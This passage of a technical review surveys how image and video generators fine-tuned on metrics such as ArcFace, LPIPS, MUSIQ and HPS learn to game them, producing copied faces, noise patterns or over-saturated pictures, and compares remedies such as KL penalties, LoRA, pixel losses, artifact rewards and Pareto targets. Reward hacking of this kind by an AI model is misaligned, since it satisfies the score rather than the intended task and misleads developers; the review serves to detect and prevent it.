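Similarity rose from 0.578 to 0.694 when measured with ArcFace, and from 0.581 to 0.699 with a second recogniser, CurricularFace. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from a pattern that only ArcFace responds to, although copying could still account for some of it.

Shen and colleagues also asked 96 volunteers to compare videos made from 50 of the test images. The volunteers saw the input photograph and two videos in random order, one from IPRO and one from the original model. They preferred IPRO for identity and rated the two about equally for visual quality, match to the prompt and amount of movement. This is good evidence that the likeness improved without an obvious loss elsewhere. But the study didn't include the versions without the KL penalty or the face pool, so it doesn't test whether people's judgments about gaming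 match Gemini's.

IPRO also improved two other models, raising similarity from 0.379 to 0.546 for the smaller Wan 2.2 5B and from 0.477 to 0.696 for the researchers' own model. An automatic measure of movement fell slightly for all three models, and the largest drop was from 8.93 to 8.31. The KL penalty adds computation because training requires the original model's prediction at each of the four steps.

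### Restricting which weights can change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another way to limit fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each layer. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, LoRA with rank 8 adds the product of a 1,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 1,000 matrix, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

In *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a super-resolution network to raise its score on MUSIQ, a no-reference metric, and the outputs developed a regular noise pattern. Training only LoRA weights removed the pattern. The table shows the effect on two networks that already used L1, perceptual and adversarial losses.

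| Network | MUSIQ | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinIR | 66.39 | 22.30 | 0.647 | 0.169 |
| SwinIR, fine-tuned with LoRA | 69.70 | 22.01 | 0.633 | 0.169 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 65.93 | 21.54 | 0.608 | 0.233 |
| Real-ESRGAN, fine-tuned with LoRA | 72.69 | 21.09 | 0.580 | 0.235 |

Three other no-reference metrics also improved, but accuracy fell slightly. In a user study, people preferred a version that combined this fine-tuning with a better choice of training targets, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. The MUSIQ score in the last row is higher than 69.64, the score obtained by using the best-scoring target image for each test picture. When a restored picture scores higher than its best available target, the higher score may come from metric gaming.

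LoRA restricts training to low-rank weight updates, but a small update can still have a large effect on the output. In the Pareto-guided experiments described below, every method trained only LoRA weights, and several still collapsed. LoRA is easy to combine with a KL penalty because switching off the update recovers the original model, so there is no need to store a second copy.

### Adding a constraint tied to the true output

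A KL penalty keeps the model near its earlier behaviour. If the training data include the correct output, a second loss can instead compare the generated image with it.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MoCha*, do this for a system that replaces a person in a video with someone else. After ordinary training, they fine-tune LoRA weights for 500 steps on an ArcFace reward plus pixel error:

$$L = (1 - R_{\text{face}}) + \lVert V - \hat{V} \rVert_2$$

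Here $R_{\text{face}}$ is the similarity between the faces in the generated video $\hat{V}$ and the reference photographs, and $V$ is the correct video. Pasting in a reference photograph would lower the first term, but it would get the pose, expression and lighting wrong, which would raise the second.

The method depends on having a correct video. The researchers made many of theirs with a game engine, which can render two characters performing the same actions in the same scene. Their example pictures show a better likeness after this stage of training. The pictures only compare results with and without the whole stage, so they don't show how much the pixel error helps prevent copying. Pixel error also brings back some tendency to blur, which is a reason to keep its weight low.

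*DiffusionReward* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces that pressure in face restoration by applying the pixel constraint only to the coarse content of the image. This leaves the model free to change fine detail such as skin texture. The method also uses LPIPS and a penalty for moving away from the original weights, along with a learned reward that is updated during training. The updates are meant to stop the model from exploiting a fixed set of weaknesses in the reward, much as a discriminator keeps adapting to the generator.

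People labelled only part of the 117,540 image pairs used to train this reward. A small classifier labelled the other pairs of restored images using six metrics, including PSNR, LPIPS, MUSIQ and NIQE, so these six metrics are weak held-out checks on a model trained with the reward.

A later method, *LRPO* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also restores faces with a reward but drops the KL penalty. During the last sampling steps, it instead pulls the model towards the path that leads to the true photograph. Dropping the penalty makes sense if the original model restores faces poorly, since staying close to it would preserve its faults. But the pull has the form of a squared error towards one correct answer, so too high a weight would bring back the averaging problem.

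For video super-resolution, LPIPS itself can act as the constraint. In *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?*, Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three networks on a pixel loss plus one of seven no-reference metrics. Most of the metrics produced coloured dots or other artificial patterns. Training on HyperIQA improved the HyperIQA score by 83%, while full-reference neural metrics got worse by up to 111%. Adding LPIPS to the loss reduced the patterns for every metric except NIMA. Kashkarov and colleagues still conclude that no-reference metrics aren't fully justified as losses for this task, because the artifacts cancel out the gain.

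### Combining several scores

Adding a second score helps only if it penalises faults that the first one misses. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, on three rewards. HPS predicts human preference, Grounding DINO detects whether the requested objects are present, and ORM checks whether the picture matches the prompt.

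Training on HPS produced bright, over-saturated pictures and lower prompt-matching scores. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved prompt matching but produced simpler scenes and lower aesthetic scores. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still too strong. All four versions also drew duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and objects that merged into each other.

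To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had marked as free of artifacts and one with artifacts. The table shows how often each score favoured the clean image, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Score | Clean picture favoured |
|---|---|
| MANIQA | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| HPS | 53% |
| ORM | 56% |
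| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in about 70% of the pairs. A mixture of HPS and Grounding DINO therefore contains very little information about artifacts, whatever weights a developer chooses.

ArtifactReward is the researchers' own addition. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, is given the picture and asked whether it has any unintended artifacts, and the score is the probability of the answer "no". An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the question to separate clean from faulty pictures in a set of about 200 labelled images. If any of those images also appear in the 202 pairs, the 80% is too high.

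Adding ArtifactReward to training made the images more realistic with every combination of rewards. The next table gives results for the larger Janus-Pro model, as scored by GPT-4o.

| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.647 | 0.588 |

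Training on HPS alone made the images less realistic than before training. Adding the artifact score made them more realistic than before training but lost most of the aesthetic gain. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic score to less exaggerated colour. If so, it doesn't necessarily mean the images are worse. Both the added reward and the evaluation come from vision-language models, which may overlook some of the same faults, so human comparisons would be a stronger test.

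Developers training a model on LPIPS or ArcFace should first collect examples of the fault. They can then test whether a new score rates clean pictures as better than faulty ones before adding it. A hundred pairs are enough to reject a score such as MANIQA, which was wrong more often than right.

### Limits that differ by prompt

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to another cause of gaming, which is that the highest score a good picture can get depends on the prompt. If a realistic picture of a plain wooden table can score at most 0.80 and one of a sunset 0.95, training that keeps pushing both towards 0.95 can raise the table picture's score above 0.80 only by making it unrealistic.

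The usual loss is a constant target minus the reward. Changing the constant doesn't change the gradient, so the target's value can't cause gaming by itself. The practical problem is that this loss keeps falling as the score rises, no matter how high the score already is. A loss based on the distance to a realistic target is lowest when the score reaches that target, so raising the score further doesn't reduce the loss.

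To set the targets, Ba and colleagues generate 50 pictures for each prompt with the original model and score them on several rewards. They discard a picture if another is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. If three pictures score (0.8, 0.5), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4), the first two stay and the third is discarded because both of the others score higher on both rewards. The remaining pictures form the Pareto frontier. Training moves the scores of new pictures towards this frontier, using optimal transport to match each picture with nearby targets.

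The system also removes unreliable rewards. GPT-4o checks the pictures at intervals for early signs of collapse. When it finds them, the system drops the responsible reward, returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues training with the remaining rewards, updating the frontier as better pictures appear. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples.

Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, starting with the CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP rewards. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model's image scored higher than the original model's on all four rewards, and how often it scored lower on all four.

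| Training method | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HP only | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| All four, equal weights | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Frontier targets, no rewards removed | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Frontier targets, weak rewards removed | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The prompt-specific targets didn't increase the share of pictures that improved on all four rewards until the system removed the weak rewards, which doubled that share. Removing weak rewards may therefore matter more than giving each prompt its own target. Training on HP alone also did better than training on an equal mix of all four. In an earlier check, HP had predicted 88% of human preferences correctly, compared with 60% for CLIP.

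Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the full method's images to those from the original model 76% of the time, from a weighted mix of the four rewards 80% of the time, and from HP alone 61% of the time. The smaller lead over HP is further evidence that one good reward can be better than a mix that includes poor ones.

Computing the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the total training time, and each training step took 3% longer. For most developers, building and maintaining the system would be a larger burden than the added computation. Ba and colleagues tested general preference scores, but the same principle could apply to faces. An identity loss could stop rewarding similarity above the level typical between different real photographs of the same person. This would need separate testing, because a copied face could still reach that level.

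### Which remedies to try first

A sensible order starts with cheap changes that have direct evidence:

1. Go back to the checkpoint that does best on held-out scores, and lower the weight of the gamed loss. For faces, also check that the reference and target are different photographs.
2. If a correct output exists, keep a pixel or low-frequency loss. If the fault is a visible pattern, an adversarial loss may remove it.
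3. For reward fine-tuning, add a KL penalty and test weights a factor of ten apart. Training only LoRA weights is an easy addition.
4. If a face model copies one picture, compare its output with several varied photographs of the person.
5. If faint patterns remain in a model trained on LPIPS, replace LPIPS with E-LPIPS.
6. With several rewards, remove the ones that fail on examples of the fault. Then add a score that detects it.
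7. Try targets for each prompt last, since they need the most new code and the evidence for them on their own is mixed.

A developer should make these changes one at a time where possible, keeping the data and number of training steps the same. Otherwise, the developer may credit a new loss with an improvement that came from a shorter run or better photographs.

### Signs that a remedy has itself been gamed

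Gaming can occur even when the KL divergence from the original model is small. Suppose the KL penalty covers a million predicted values. A faint pattern that changes all of them by 0.01 has a total squared difference of 100, while a new expression that changes 1% of them by 0.3 has a total of 900. The penalty would discourage the expression nine times as strongly as the pattern. If the divergence stays low but patterns appear in smooth areas, or faces move less than in the original model's videos, the penalty hasn't prevented gaming.

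When training uses a pool of target faces, the warning sign of gaming is high similarity to every photograph with little change in expression. The identity score doesn't reward movement, so the developer can measure eye and mouth movement separately and compare it with real videos.

LPIPS can reveal a problem even when it is part of the loss. In experiments by Kashkarov and colleagues, LPIPS improved only slightly when artificial patterns remained, whereas training on it normally improves it a lot. PSNR and SSIM barely changed and missed some of the patterns, although they had exposed the gaming of LPIPS in the JPEG experiment. E-LPIPS needs a check from outside the VGG family, because random transformations don't remove weaknesses that its features have in every position.

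A developer who trains on a mixture of rewards should plot each one separately, as with two face recognisers. If the outputs score higher than the best real images, that is another reason to inspect them.

If the score from an artifact detector used in training keeps improving while people find just as many faults in a fresh random sample of images, the model has learned to exploit the detector. Checking the sample with a different vision-language model is a quick first step, but people should label at least some of the images, including ones the detector rates as clean.
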